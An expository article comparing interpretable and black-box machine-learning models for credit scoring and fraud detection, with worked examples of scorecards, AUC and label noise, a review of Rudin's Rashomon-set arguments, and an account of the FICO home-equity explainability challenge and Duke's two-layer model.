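# Do interpretable models lose accuracy on credit and fraud data?

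## The models, the tasks and the measures

Credit scoring uses the records of past borrowers to estimate how likely a new applicant is to fall behind on a loan. Fraud detection similarly uses past transactions to estimate how likely a new one is to be fraudulent. For decades the standard tool was a short statistical formula. The main alternative now is machine learning, especially methods that add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, cite a European Banking Authority figure that 54% of European banks used AI to assess credit in November 2024. They add that logistic regression and its close relatives are still the dominant models banks use to estimate the probability of default.

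A person can follow the whole calculation of an interpretable model, while a black-box model is too complex for that. Lenders and fraud teams often hear that interpretable models must predict less accurately, a claim that is disputed. Schwartz and colleagues cite five papers for the view that the simplicity of logistic regression can reduce its performance, while Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because logistic regression is the most rigid of the interpretable models, and several others fall between it and the black boxes in flexibility.

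### What the data look like

The data for both tasks are tables in which each row is one case. One column holds the label, the outcome that the lender learned afterwards, and each of the others holds a feature, a fact available at the moment of decision. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses a typical dataset, released by the credit-scoring company FICO. Each row is a homeowner's application for a home equity line of credit, a loan that is secured on the house and drawn on as needed. The 23 features come from anonymized credit bureau records. The label marks whether the borrower was at least 90 days late at any point in the 24 months after the account opened. This definition of default is a choice, and a limit of 60 days or a window of 12 months would give some of the same people a different label.

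Each row in a fraud table is a transaction. The features might be the amount, the hour, the country and the number of payments on the same card in the past hour, and the label records whether the bank later confirmed fraud. Fraud is far rarer than default, occurring in perhaps one payment in a thousand, and this changes which measures are useful.

In both tasks, the analyst fits a model on some rows and tests it on others not used for fitting. If the rows have dates, the analyst can run an out-of-time test, which uses only cases later than every training case. This test is closer to how a lender will use the model.

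### Why lenders want a model they can read

A readable model helps both the lender and the borrower. An analyst can notice that a feature pushes risk in the wrong direction, and a loan officer can see whether the score already accounts for a borrower's particular circumstance. Borrowers get consistent advice. Chen and colleagues describe two messages that the same person might receive about one proprietary credit score, one praising them for keeping card usage under 30% and the other warning that having fewer than five open accounts looks risky. Without seeing how the two facts enter the score, nobody can tell whether this person should open more accounts.

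There are legal reasons too. A US lender that refuses an applicant must give its principal reasons in an adverse action notice. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary on the rule, those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". That duty still stands in late 2026, although the bureau has withdrawn two circulars that applied it to complex algorithms and AI models, both listed under 12 May 2025 in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The bureau also amended the regulation from 21 July 2026, but the three changes described in the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* don't affect the notice. Bank supervisors replaced their 2011 model-risk rules in April 2026. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), inherent risk rises with a model's complexity, and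 interpretability measures are one way to check a model's soundness. The guidance is unenforceable and mainly concerns banks with over $30 billion in assets. The EU's AI Act treats scoring a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use but exempts fraud detection. The duties on stand-alone high-risk systems were due in August 2026 and now begin on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. None of these rules prescribes a type of model, so a lender may use a black box if it can meet them.

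### The models, from the most restricted to the least

Logistic regression gives each feature a single weight and adds up the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of default, p / (1 − p) is the odds, ln is the natural logarithm, the x's are the k features and the b's are the weights. If z is the sum on the right, the probability is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Fitting the model means finding the weights that give the smallest log-loss, which is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Log-loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A 99% forecast of default for someone who repaid adds a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.7 for a 50% forecast.

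Each one-unit increase in a feature multiplies the odds by e raised to the feature's weight, regardless of the other features. If late payments have a weight of 0.5, each late payment multiplies the odds by 1.65, from the first to the tenth. In this model, the effect of late payments can't level off or be stronger for people who are also close to their card limits.

Binning removes the first of these limits. The analyst cuts a numeric feature into ranges and gives each range its own weight, and the table of weights is a scorecard. Lenders have long built scores this way, often grouping related features. According to Chen and colleagues, FICO's score uses five groups. The borrower's repayment record counts for 35% of the score, current debts for 30% and the age of the credit file for 15%, while recently opened credit and the variety of credit types count for 10% each.

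Here is a small scorecard in which more points mean more risk. The points for the external risk estimate, a summary of other risk ratings on which higher is safer, come from the model that Chen and colleagues fitted to the FICO data. The other two features and the starting value of −2.00 are made up for illustration.

| Feature | Range | Points |
|---|---|---|
| External risk estimate | below 64 | +1.799 |
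| | 64 to 70 | +1.017 |
| | 71 to 75 | +0.269 |
| | 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
| | 81 or more | −1.094 |
| Share of card limits in use | below 30% | −0.40 |
| | 30% to 69% | +0.10 |
| | 70% or more | +0.60 |
| Late payments in two years | none | −0.30 |
| | one | +0.35 |
| | two or more | +0.90 |

An applicant with an estimate of 72 who uses 45% of their card limits and has one late payment gets 0.269, 0.10 and 0.35 points for these. Adding the starting value gives −1.281. The odds of default are e^(−1.281), or 0.278, so the probability is 0.278 / 1.278, about 22%.

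Scorecards in use usually reverse the sign and rescale to whole numbers, so that a higher score means repayment is more likely. If a score of 600 means even odds and every 20 points double the odds of repayment, one unit of log-odds equals 20 / ln 2, or about 28.9 points, and this applicant scores 637.

If the lender refuses anyone above 20%, the notice must give a reason. One method the CFPB accepts is to compare the applicant, feature by feature, with people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05 points on the three features. The applicant is slightly better than they are on the first two and 0.30 worse on the third, the late payment, so that is the reason for the refusal. This takes one subtraction per feature, which largely explains why scorecards have lasted.

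The real points in the table also satisfy a monotonicity constraint, which means that predicted risk can only rise, or only fall, as a feature grows. Chen and colleagues build this in through overlapping ranges. An estimate below 81 adds 0.768, below 76 a further 0.595, below 71 a further 0.748 and below 64 a further 0.782, and everyone whose estimate is not missing gets −1.094. Someone with an estimate of 33 gets all five, for a total of 1.799. The fitting keeps the first four numbers from being negative, so predicted risk can never go up as the estimate improves. They chose the cut points one feature at a time, splitting repeatedly wherever the split best separated good borrowers from bad.

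A scorecard adds up its features separately. Penalized logistic tree regression, which Schwartz and colleagues describe, also accounts for combinations of two features. It finds one threshold for each feature, then adds yes/no rules for pairs of features, such as "income is below its threshold and card use is above its threshold". A logistic regression then weights the original features and all the rules, with a penalty that keeps the weights small.

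A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each straight line with a curve:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which is the probability p for a yes/no label. The link function g is the log-odds in credit work, and each f is a curve for one feature. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line, and a scorecard is the case where every curve is a step function with a few steps.

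The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that learns its curves from the data through many small corrections. It starts from the same constant prediction for every case. It then fits a tiny tree to the current errors, splitting only on the first feature, multiplies the tree's output by a small learning rate and adds the result to the prediction. It recomputes the errors and does the same for each remaining feature in turn, then starts another round. Schwartz and colleagues put the number of iterations at up to ten thousand. Because the steps are so small, the order of the features hardly matters. At the end, the program adds together all the trees for each feature. Each tree is a step function of that feature, so their sum is too, and the thousands of trees reduce to one curve per feature that can be plotted.

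An EBM can also include terms for chosen pairs of features, f(x₁, x₂). It fits these in the same way, and a reader can inspect each one as a colored grid. Pair terms can represent interactions, which a plain GAM cannot. For example, heavy card use may add more risk for someone who has just opened three accounts.

A single decision tree sends each case through a series of yes/no tests, such as "is the external risk estimate below 71?", until it reaches an end point, or leaf. The predicted probability is the share of defaulters among the training cases in that leaf. Because later tests depend on the results of earlier ones, a tree can capture interactions between variables without the modeller specifying them. But a tree with ten leaves can give at most ten different probabilities, however many applicants there are. A tree with few leaves is called sparse. Most software builds trees from the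 top down, choosing the best available split at each point, though newer algorithms can find the best tree of a given size and prove that it is optimal.

Gradient boosting keeps the trees and gives up the small size. It predicts with a sum of m trees, often several hundred, each of which may split on any features:

z(x) = t₁(x) + t₂(x) + … + tₘ(x)

The sum z is again the log-odds. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the usual programs. XGBoost adds one tree at a time, fitting each to correct the errors of the trees before it. For every training case, it computes the slope of the log-loss, p − y, and its curvature, p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of default and y is 1 for a defaulter and 0 otherwise. The best value for a leaf is minus the sum of its slopes, divided by the sum of its curvatures plus a penalty λ that keeps leaf values small. Suppose a leaf holds three borrowers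 with a current prediction of 20%, one of whom defaulted. The slopes are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8, which sum to −0.4, and the curvatures sum to 0.48. With λ = 1, the leaf value is 0.4 / 1.48, or about 0.27, which raises the prediction for all three to about 25% before any learning rate shrinks the step.

EBM and XGBoost both correct errors with small trees, but XGBoost's trees mix features, so their sum can't be reduced to a set of curves. Random forests, which average many large trees, and neural networks are black boxes for the same reason. So are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that are pretrained on many tables and predict on a new one without ordinary training.

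A lender that uses a black-box model can add a post-hoc explanation, which is an approximate account of the model's output produced by a separate method after training. The two common methods in credit scoring are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to cases similar to the one being explained. SHAP adds the features in every possible order, records how much the prediction changes when a given feature is added, and averages those changes. The computing time for the exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of features, so programs use faster methods, including one for tree-based models.

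"Interpretable" covers models of very different sizes. On 23 features, a logistic regression has 24 numbers, a scorecard with five ranges per feature has 116, and a ten-leaf tree has nine tests and ten probabilities. An EBM whose curves have 200 steps each holds about 4,600 numbers, not far from the 8,000 leaf values of a boosted model with 500 trees of 16 leaves. The EBM is readable because its numbers are arranged into 23 charts, though someone still has to read them all. Rudin holds that no single definition of interpretability can serve every field and that people can handle about seven things at once, plus or minus two. The small tree easily meets that standard, but the EBM does not, at least not in one sitting. Rudin also places lightly constrained models on the same spectrum, which would include boosted trees under a monotonicity constraint, and extends "black box" to any proprietary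 formula. In that sense a secret scorecard is a black box to the borrower, but its accuracy depends on its form, which is simple.

### Measures of accuracy

The usual measure in credit scoring is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random good borrower. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

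Six borrowers are enough to show how the AUC is computed. Three defaulted, with predicted probabilities of default of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.30, and three repaid, with 0.45, 0.20 and 0.10. Matching each defaulter with each borrower who repaid gives nine pairs. The defaulter at 0.70 ranks above all three who repaid, and the defaulters at 0.40 and 0.30 each rank above two. Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.78. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair, which matters for a ten-leaf tree because everyone in a leaf has the same score.

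Banks often report the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1, or 0.56 here. It is different from the Gini index that some programs use to choose splits in a tree. A lead of 0.01 in AUC is a lead of 0.02 in Gini, so a reader comparing two reports has to know which measure each one uses. The accuracy gap is the AUC, or another stated measure, of the best black-box model minus that of the interpretable model on the same test data. With only a few hundred defaulters in the test data, the sampling error of an AUC can be larger than the gap.

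Five other measures appear often. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest difference, over all cut-offs, between the share of defaulters and the share of good borrowers at or above the cut-off. In the example it is 0.67, at a cut-off of 0.30. Accuracy is the share of cases that a model classifies correctly at a given cut-off. It is a poor guide to fraud detection, because a model that passes every payment is 99.9% accurate when one in a thousand is fraudulent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are frauds, and recall is the share of frauds that the model flags. At the same rate of fraud, a model that flags 80% of frauds and 1% of honest payments has a precision of about 7%. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, which AUC does not measure. Halving every prediction for the six borrowers would leave the AUC at 0.78, but a lender who set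 interest rates by the halved predictions would charge too little.

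## Arguments about whether a cost must exist

Researchers have argued in general terms about whether a readable model must predict worse, often without considering a particular set of loans. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case that it need not. The opposing argument starts from a short piece of set theory that nobody disputes. Most of the disagreement is over how much that set theory matters when outcomes are as hard to predict as loan defaults.

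### Rudin's argument

In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, called for proposals on explainable AI and included a curve showing performance falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. Rudin, in a 2018 paper that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a year later, objects that the curve isn't based on data. She notes that its axes have no units and that it isn't clear which algorithms would produce it. She adds that comparing CART, a tree-building program from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 would not be a fair test of interpretable models. Her objection removes a popular piece of evidence for the trade-off, but showing that no trade-off exists would take other evidence.

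Rudin argues from experience with tables whose columns mean something, such as income or the number of late payments. She holds that on such data, once the analyst has prepared it, deep networks, boosted trees and random forests often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of if-then rules. Tuning one algorithm can change the results more than switching to another. She blames publishing habits for much of the apparent difference. Reviewers reject papers that report small gains, so researchers pick datasets that suit their method and tune its rivals less. Researchers promoting an interpretable model likewise have little reason to tune XGBoost well. Her condition that the data be prepared also matters for credit, because preparation includes binning, which turns a logistic regression into a more flexible scorecard.

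Rudin also argues that interpretability can improve accuracy. From 2007 she worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using cable records dating back to the 1880s and trouble tickets typed by dispatchers. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and boosting did no better than logistic regression. But the power engineers could read the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data. Fixing those faults improved accuracy significantly. This is good advice about how to build a model, but it leaves open which model to use at the end, because a team can clean its data with the help of a readable model and then fit a boosted model to the cleaned data. The accuracy gap is whatever difference remains between the two models.

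Rudin therefore concludes that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to use a black box. For certain high-stakes decisions, she suggests a rule that would forbid a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, and she names credit scoring as a possible case. A weaker version would only require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The case for the weaker rule doesn't depend on whether the trade-off exists, because the reports would provide the data needed to find out.

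Rudin also makes a wider claim in the 2018 paper, which results on loan tables can neither support nor refute. She writes that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, and she extends the point to images. Her group built neural networks that label a photo of a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training photos, and these were about as accurate as the black-box networks they were built from. Someone could reject her claim about images and still accept the one about tables.

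Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests, wrote in 2001 that accuracy generally requires more complex methods. Rudin's 2025 reply, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, separates noisy problems from non-noisy ones. In a non-noisy problem, the inputs determine the label, as they do when the task is to tell whether a photo contains a chair. In a noisy one, two applicants with identical records can have different outcomes. Rudin grants that very complex networks dominate vision and language, but holds that for noisy outcomes the trade-off "does not exist". This is stronger than her 2018 position, which was only that a trade-off is not necessary. According to the summary of her 2024 talk, *The Marriage of Noise and Simplicity*, added complexity often fails on noisy problems, and in many cases "it simply cannot work".

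The meaning of "simple" has also changed. In 2018 logistic regression was on the list of models that perform as well as complex ones. In 2025 Rudin counts GAMs and optimized trees as simple, calls linear models too simple, and agrees that a trade-off will appear if someone compares only linear models with the most complex ones. The 2025 argument therefore gives no assurance that a lender using logistic regression on raw features isn't losing accuracy.

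### Why a restricted class can't contain a better model

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid defining interpretability and treat it as a restriction. Let H be all the models under consideration and H_I the ones that somebody judges interpretable. Every member of H_I is also in H. If R(h) is the risk of model h, the probability that it misclassifies a new case, then

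min R(h) over H ≤ min R(h) over H_I

because a search over more models can't have a worse best result. Credit models fit this description well. Each step function in a scorecard is a small tree that splits on a single feature, so every scorecard is a sum of trees, as is every EBM and every single decision tree. Gradient boosting searches among sums of trees. With unlimited data and a perfect search, the interpretable model could at best tie.

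No lender has unlimited data, and a fitted model is not the best in its class. Dziugaite and colleagues split its risk into two parts:

R(fitted model) = R*(class) + [R(fitted model) − R*(class)]

R*(class), the approximation error, is the lowest risk that any member of the class achieves. It cannot fall when the class shrinks. The part in brackets is the estimation error, the extra risk from choosing a model using a limited sample. It usually falls when the class shrinks, because a small class has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the data.

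Here is an example with made-up error rates, in which 100 times as much data cuts the estimation error by a factor of ten.

| | Scorecard | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible in the class | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Estimation error with 5,000 loans | 0.3 points | 1.2 points |
| Risk with 5,000 loans | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Estimation error with 500,000 loans | 0.03 points | 0.12 points |
| Risk with 500,000 loans | 27.03% | 26.62% |

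The scorecard wins on the small sample and loses on the large one, and the two tie at about 16,000 loans. The factor of ten comes from a standard result. Estimation error is at most twice the worst difference between training error and true error anywhere in the class, and with probability at least 1 − δ that difference is no more than a constant times

√((d + ln(1/δ)) / m)

where m is the number of training cases and d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. A linear rule on 23 features has a VC dimension of 24, while a sum of hundreds of trees has a very much larger one.

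So which class is more accurate depends on how much data there is relative to the flexibility of the larger class. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability can occur. A scorecard could plausibly be more accurate on a sample of 10,000 loans, but a bank with millions of loans has much less reason to expect that. But the bound is a worst case, and boosting programs take small steps and stop early, which keeps their estimation error well below what the size of the class suggests. A complex class alone is therefore a weak reason to expect overfitting.

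Another source of error, which bears on interpretable models in particular, is that the search may fail to find the best model in the class. Dziugaite and colleagues consider rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. Finding a good rule of this kind is computationally infeasible in general, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. The problem becomes easy if the program may express the same rule as one long list of conditions, built from every possible trio of simple ones. With 23 yes/no features there are about 97,000 trios, and nobody could read the result. Similarly, a sparse tree built by CART may perform poorly only because the top-down search missed a better tree of the same size. In 2025, Rudin complained that Breiman had judged all decision trees by CART's results.

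### Many good models, some of them simple

Interpretable models are a subset of all models, but that doesn't determine how large the accuracy gap is. The main argument that it should be small starts from Breiman's own observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), replied that he had seen this in his own work. Models with 27 to 36 features performed the same on his test sample, and a scorecard he nicknamed the Fat Scorecard slightly beat a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman thought Hoadley's case was an exception, while Rudin thinks it is the norm. Hoadley's comparison used a single dataset, and a neural network from before 2001 is weak by today's standards.

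The Rashomon set makes the observation precise. For a class F, a measure of loss L and a tolerance θ, it is

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

where f̂ is the model with the lowest loss on the training data. With error rate as the loss and θ = 0.01, the set holds every model within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that falls in the set. Informally, if a great many models are good, one of them is probably simple.

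Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, prove versions of this. One is a thought experiment in which a simple class is formed by drawing models at random from a complex class of 100,000, of which 1% are good. With 526 draws, there is a 99% chance that the best simple model's training error is no worse than the best complex model's true error, give or take the tolerance and a small sampling term. If only 0.1% are good, the same chance requires 5,156 draws.

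They call this example artificial, and the artificial part matters for credit. Scorecards are not a random sample of sums of trees, because none of them contains an interaction. If every good model for some portfolio has to treat heavy card use differently for people who have just opened new accounts, then none of those models is a scorecard, even if there are a million of them.

Their more realistic theorem replaces the random draw with two conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model within a distance δ, where distance measures how much the two models' outputs differ. The loss must also be smooth, meaning that models a distance δ apart differ in loss by at most Kδ for some constant K. Under these conditions, the Rashomon set contains at least as many simple models as the number of separate balls of radius δ that fit inside it. The closeness condition matters most, because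 if a simple model lies within δ of the best complex one, smoothness alone limits its extra loss to Kδ, however many other good models there are. Whether closeness holds depends on the data and on which simple models are allowed.

### Where noise comes in

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues in four steps that so many models are good because outcomes are uncertain.

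1. Noise in the labels makes the loss more variable. A model that is wrong on 20% of cases has a loss with variance 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If 15% of labels flip at random, its measured error is 29% and the variance is 0.21.
2. Higher variance widens the possible difference between training error and true error.
3. Analysts notice the difference in cross-validation and switch to a simpler class. In an experiment on four datasets, the best depth for a CART tree fell as the researchers added noise. The best number of boosted trees fell too.
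4. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models is good. The researchers measured this on 19 datasets, with trees up to depth seven and linear models with up to four features.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat the estimation-error argument, with noise as the reason the error is large, so the effect weakens as the sample grows. The researchers also say that experiments support the link between noise and large Rashomon sets more than theorems do.

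Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, quantify how label noise favors simpler models. Suppose a program minimizes a tree's error rate plus a penalty of λ for each leaf. If labels flip at a rate r below one half, a model's expected measured error is (1 − 2r) times its error on the clean labels, plus r. The added r is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the choice. Dividing the rest by 1 − 2r shows that this is equivalent to using clean labels with a penalty of λ / (1 − 2r). With λ = 0.01 and r = 0.15, an extra leaf has to cut the clean error by 1.43 percentage points to be worth adding, compared with 1 point without noise. The best tree on noisy data is therefore never larger than the best tree on clean data, and it may be smaller. If it is smaller, it has a higher error on the clean labels, so the simplification still loses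 some accuracy.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) accept in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that the argument fails when there is no noise. If a complicated function determines every label with certainty, there may be very few good models. A post-hoc explanation is in this position because it imitates a black-box model, whose outputs contain no randomness. It therefore faces a trade-off between simplicity and fidelity, even where an interpretable model trained on the actual outcomes does not.

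### Do the assumptions hold for credit data?

The assumption that labels are noisy holds for FICO's home-equity data. About half the cases are defaults, and no model in the comparison by Rudin and colleagues classifies more than 74% of cases correctly. Boosted trees score slightly below logistic regression in AUC, but the gap is smaller than the spread between test folds. An experiment by Semenova and colleagues, who added noise to 12 datasets, also suggests the FICO labels are noisy. For most datasets, good trees disagreed with each other more as noise rose, but for the FICO data the disagreement stayed about the same, probably because the labels were already so noisy.

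Evidence on the size of the Rashomon set is harder to use. In the 2019 study, Semenova and colleagues tested 38 public datasets with a tolerance of five percentage points of error. Where the set was large, five standard algorithms performed within about five points of each other. A lender would consider five points a very large difference, since disputes over credit models often concern 0.01 or 0.02 of AUC. Semenova and colleagues report that the results did not seem sensitive to the tolerance, but agreement within five points doesn't rule out a one-point gap. Even a "large" Rashomon ratio in the study is only about 10⁻³⁷ percent, measured among trees of depth seven. At that ratio the random-draw theorem would require a simple class of more than 10³⁹ models, so the ratio may help to rank datasets but gives a lender no guarantee.

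Closeness is the assumption most in doubt. Rudin and colleagues defend it for trees by noting that any boosted model is equivalent to a single deeper tree, which shallower trees can then approximate. But the single tree that reproduces several hundred boosted trees can be enormous, which leaves open how well a tree with ten leaves can approximate it. For additive models, closeness requires that interactions between features be weak. That may be true of one portfolio and false of another, so it has to be measured for each.

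The theory also mostly measures error by the number of misclassified cases, while lenders rank applicants. On four credit datasets, including FICO's, Boner and colleagues report that trees with four or five leaves match the accuracy of black-box models. But accuracy is measured at a single cut-off. A tree this small can match a boosted model there and still give the same score to large groups of applicants whom the boosted model would rank. The result is therefore weak evidence about the gap in AUC.

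### What label noise does to a gap

The effect of label noise on AUC can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Suppose half of all borrowers truly default, and each label flips with probability r, regardless of the borrower's features. Let A be the model's AUC against the true labels. The observed AUC is computed over pairs of one recorded defaulter and one recorded good borrower. Because the classes are balanced, a share r of each recorded group truly belongs to the other, so there are four kinds of pair.

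| Recorded defaulter is really | Recorded good borrower is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| a defaulter | good | (1 − r)² | A |
| a defaulter | a defaulter | r(1 − r) | ½ |
| good | good | r(1 − r) | ½ |
| good | a defaulter | r² | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

observed AUC = (1 − r)²A + r(1 − r) + r²(1 − A) = (1 − 2r)A + r

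and subtracting 0.5 from both sides gives

observed AUC − 0.5 = (1 − 2r)(A − 0.5)

The same factor applies to every model, so it also shrinks the gap between any two. If a boosted model has a true AUC of 0.80 and a scorecard has 0.78, their observed AUCs at r = 0.15 are 0.710 and 0.696, and the gap shrinks from 0.02 to 0.014. At r = 0.25 the gap is 0.01, and it reaches zero only at r = 0.5, when the labels carry no information. Semenova and colleagues cite reports of 8% to 38.5% label noise in real datasets, so a rate of 15% is not extreme.

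Defaults are usually much rarer than one in two, so the same label noise shrinks the gap more. If 5% of borrowers truly default and 1% of labels flip, about one recorded defaulter in six is really a good borrower, and a gap of 0.02 shrinks to about 0.017. With balanced classes, a 1% flip rate would shrink it only to 0.0196.

Whether a lender should use the AUC gap of 0.02 or the smaller gap of 0.014 depends on where the noise comes from. If clerks record some repaid loans as defaults, the lender's losses still follow the true outcomes, so the relevant gap is 0.02. If the noise is bad luck, such as a job loss that couldn't be predicted from a credit file, the losses follow the outcomes as they happened, so the relevant gap is 0.014. In both cases the smaller gap is harder to detect, because the sampling error of an AUC doesn't shrink along with the gap. Detecting a difference of 0.014 takes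 about twice as many test cases as detecting one of 0.02.

Rudin goes too far in concluding that noisy outcomes eliminate the trade-off. Her account of the theory also requires that the simple class of models can represent the complex class well enough, and noise doesn't make that true. Noise can make a simple model more accurate than a complex one on a small sample, where the complex model overfits. On a large sample, noise shrinks the better model's advantage but doesn't remove it.

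## The FICO challenge and its home-equity data

Researchers have to test whether an interpretable model comes close enough to a complex one in accuracy, because theory doesn't settle it. For credit, much of that testing has used a single dataset of about 10,000 home-equity borrowers, which FICO released for a public competition.

### What FICO asked for and how it judged the entries

FICO announced the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge on 7 December 2017, with Google and five universities as partners, according to Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google*. In a release the following April, FICO (2018) said it wanted to help eliminate the "Black Box" nature of machine learning, because algorithms without explanations can't meet regulatory requirements. According to the notice to entrants, reproduced with a copy of the data on OpenML's *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023), FICO wanted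 both high accuracy and explainability, and its own data scientists would assess the explanations. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) add in their challenge entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, that FICO wanted explanations of the whole model and of each prediction, and monotonicity constraints on several features.

Most entrants built a black box and then explained it, as the organizers expected. Rudin's own team, based mainly at Duke, submitted a model that was interpretable throughout. Rudin and Joanna Radin wrote about the contest in a 2019 article. Its abstract, on We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, says the team "did not follow the rules".

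The challenge had two rounds of judging, and nobody told the entrants the criteria in advance. According to FICO, first-round scores depended on how long the explanations took to read and how useful they were to a data scientist who could not see the model's prediction. Chen and colleagues (2021) report that the judges saw partial explanations for four borrowers and had to guess what the model predicted for each. The judges could not use the entrants' interactive tools or check whether an explanation matched the model behind it. This procedure favors short explanations, since a reader can apply a two-line rule in seconds.

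IBM Research won this round with a small set of if-then rules. The New York University team took second place. Its members included the undergraduates Oscar Gomez and Steffen Holter, profiled in NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*. FICO ran the second round itself and ranked Duke first, which earned the team the FICO Recognition Award. Chen and colleagues don't know how FICO scored that round. Neither round's prizes are much evidence of accuracy, so the accuracy gap has to be judged from tests that researchers ran on the data.

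### The data

Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023) report in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk* that the file covers 10,459 people who took out home-equity lines of credit between March 2000 and March 2002. In March 2003, FICO recorded that 5,459 of them had been at least 90 days late and 5,000 had not. The label is supposed to cover the 24 months after an account opens, but anyone who opened a line after March 2001 had held it for less than that. If the dates are right, some borrowers count as good only because FICO recorded their status before the 24 months were up.

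Default is far rarer among home-equity borrowers in general than in this file. FICO resampled the file to make the classes nearly equal, and Chen and colleagues add that the population had already been screened for people at risk of default, using a rule FICO did not disclose. Resampling doesn't bias AUC, which compares one defaulter with one good borrower at a time, but it does inflate the predicted probabilities. Demo 1, the Duke team's example borrower, has a predicted risk of 95.2%, or odds of 19.8. If FICO sampled at random within each class and 2% of a lender's borrowers really default, the odds must be divided by about 53, which lowers Demo 1's risk to about 27%.

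The 23 features cover the external risk estimate, the age of the borrower's accounts (called trades), late payments, recent credit inquiries, and balances as a share of limits. They don't include income, the value of the house, or the size of the loan, which a lender would normally know.

Negative numbers mark missing values, and there are three codes:

- −9: no bureau record, or no investigation
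- −8: no usable accounts or inquiries
- −7: the condition never occurred, for example no late payments

In 588 rows every feature is −9, which marks an empty file. OpenML's cleaned copy drops these rows, leaving 9,871, the same number that Davis and colleagues use. In the dropped rows, 323 people (55%) defaulted, compared with 52% of the rest, so having an empty file is almost unrelated to risk here.

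The −7 code can badly distort a plain logistic regression. For example, months since the last late payment is 60 for someone who was late five years ago, 0 for someone who was late this month, and −7 for someone who has never been late. More months should mean less risk, so if the analyst leaves the codes in as ordinary numbers, a model with a single weight per feature treats the person who has never been late as slightly riskier than the one who just missed a payment. A tree can separate the code from the real values with an extra split, and a scorecard gives the code its own points.

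For many of the features, FICO also specified whether predicted risk must rise or fall as the feature increases. Predicted risk must fall as the external risk estimate or the average age of accounts rises, and it must rise with the share of card limits in use. *Heloc credits*, an online tutorial on the data, lists a required direction for most features and none for the rest.

### Duke's two-layer additive risk model

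The Duke model starts as a scorecard. Features with a required direction get the same overlapping ranges and non-negative weights as the external risk estimate, and the other features get ordinary ranges with unrestricted weights. Each of the three missing codes has its own points for each feature.

The team then sorted the 23 features by hand into ten groups, or subscales, with one to four features in each. Trade Open Time, for example, contains the months since the oldest account, the months since the newest, and the average age of all accounts. Each subscale is a small logistic regression that predicts default from its own features alone:

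rₖ = σ(bₖ + the points for the features in group k)

where σ is the usual logistic conversion of a sum into a probability. The second layer adds up the ten probabilities with non-negative weights α and converts the total again:

r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

The external risk estimate has its own subscale. The team's display converts the 1.799 points for an estimate of 33 into a risk of 81.9%, which implies a starting value b of about −0.29. For an estimate of 81 or more, the subscale gives a risk of 20%. Loan officers can read either percentage as an applicant's risk if they know nothing else about the applicant.

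The model is not quite a GAM, because it applies σ to each subscale before the second layer adds them up. One more delinquency point raises the delinquency subscale from 50% to 73% if the borrower's points sum to 0, but only from 88% to 95% if they already sum to 2. So the effect of a late payment depends on the other delinquency features, and further bad marks in the same group eventually add little. Features in different groups interact only through the final conversion to a probability.

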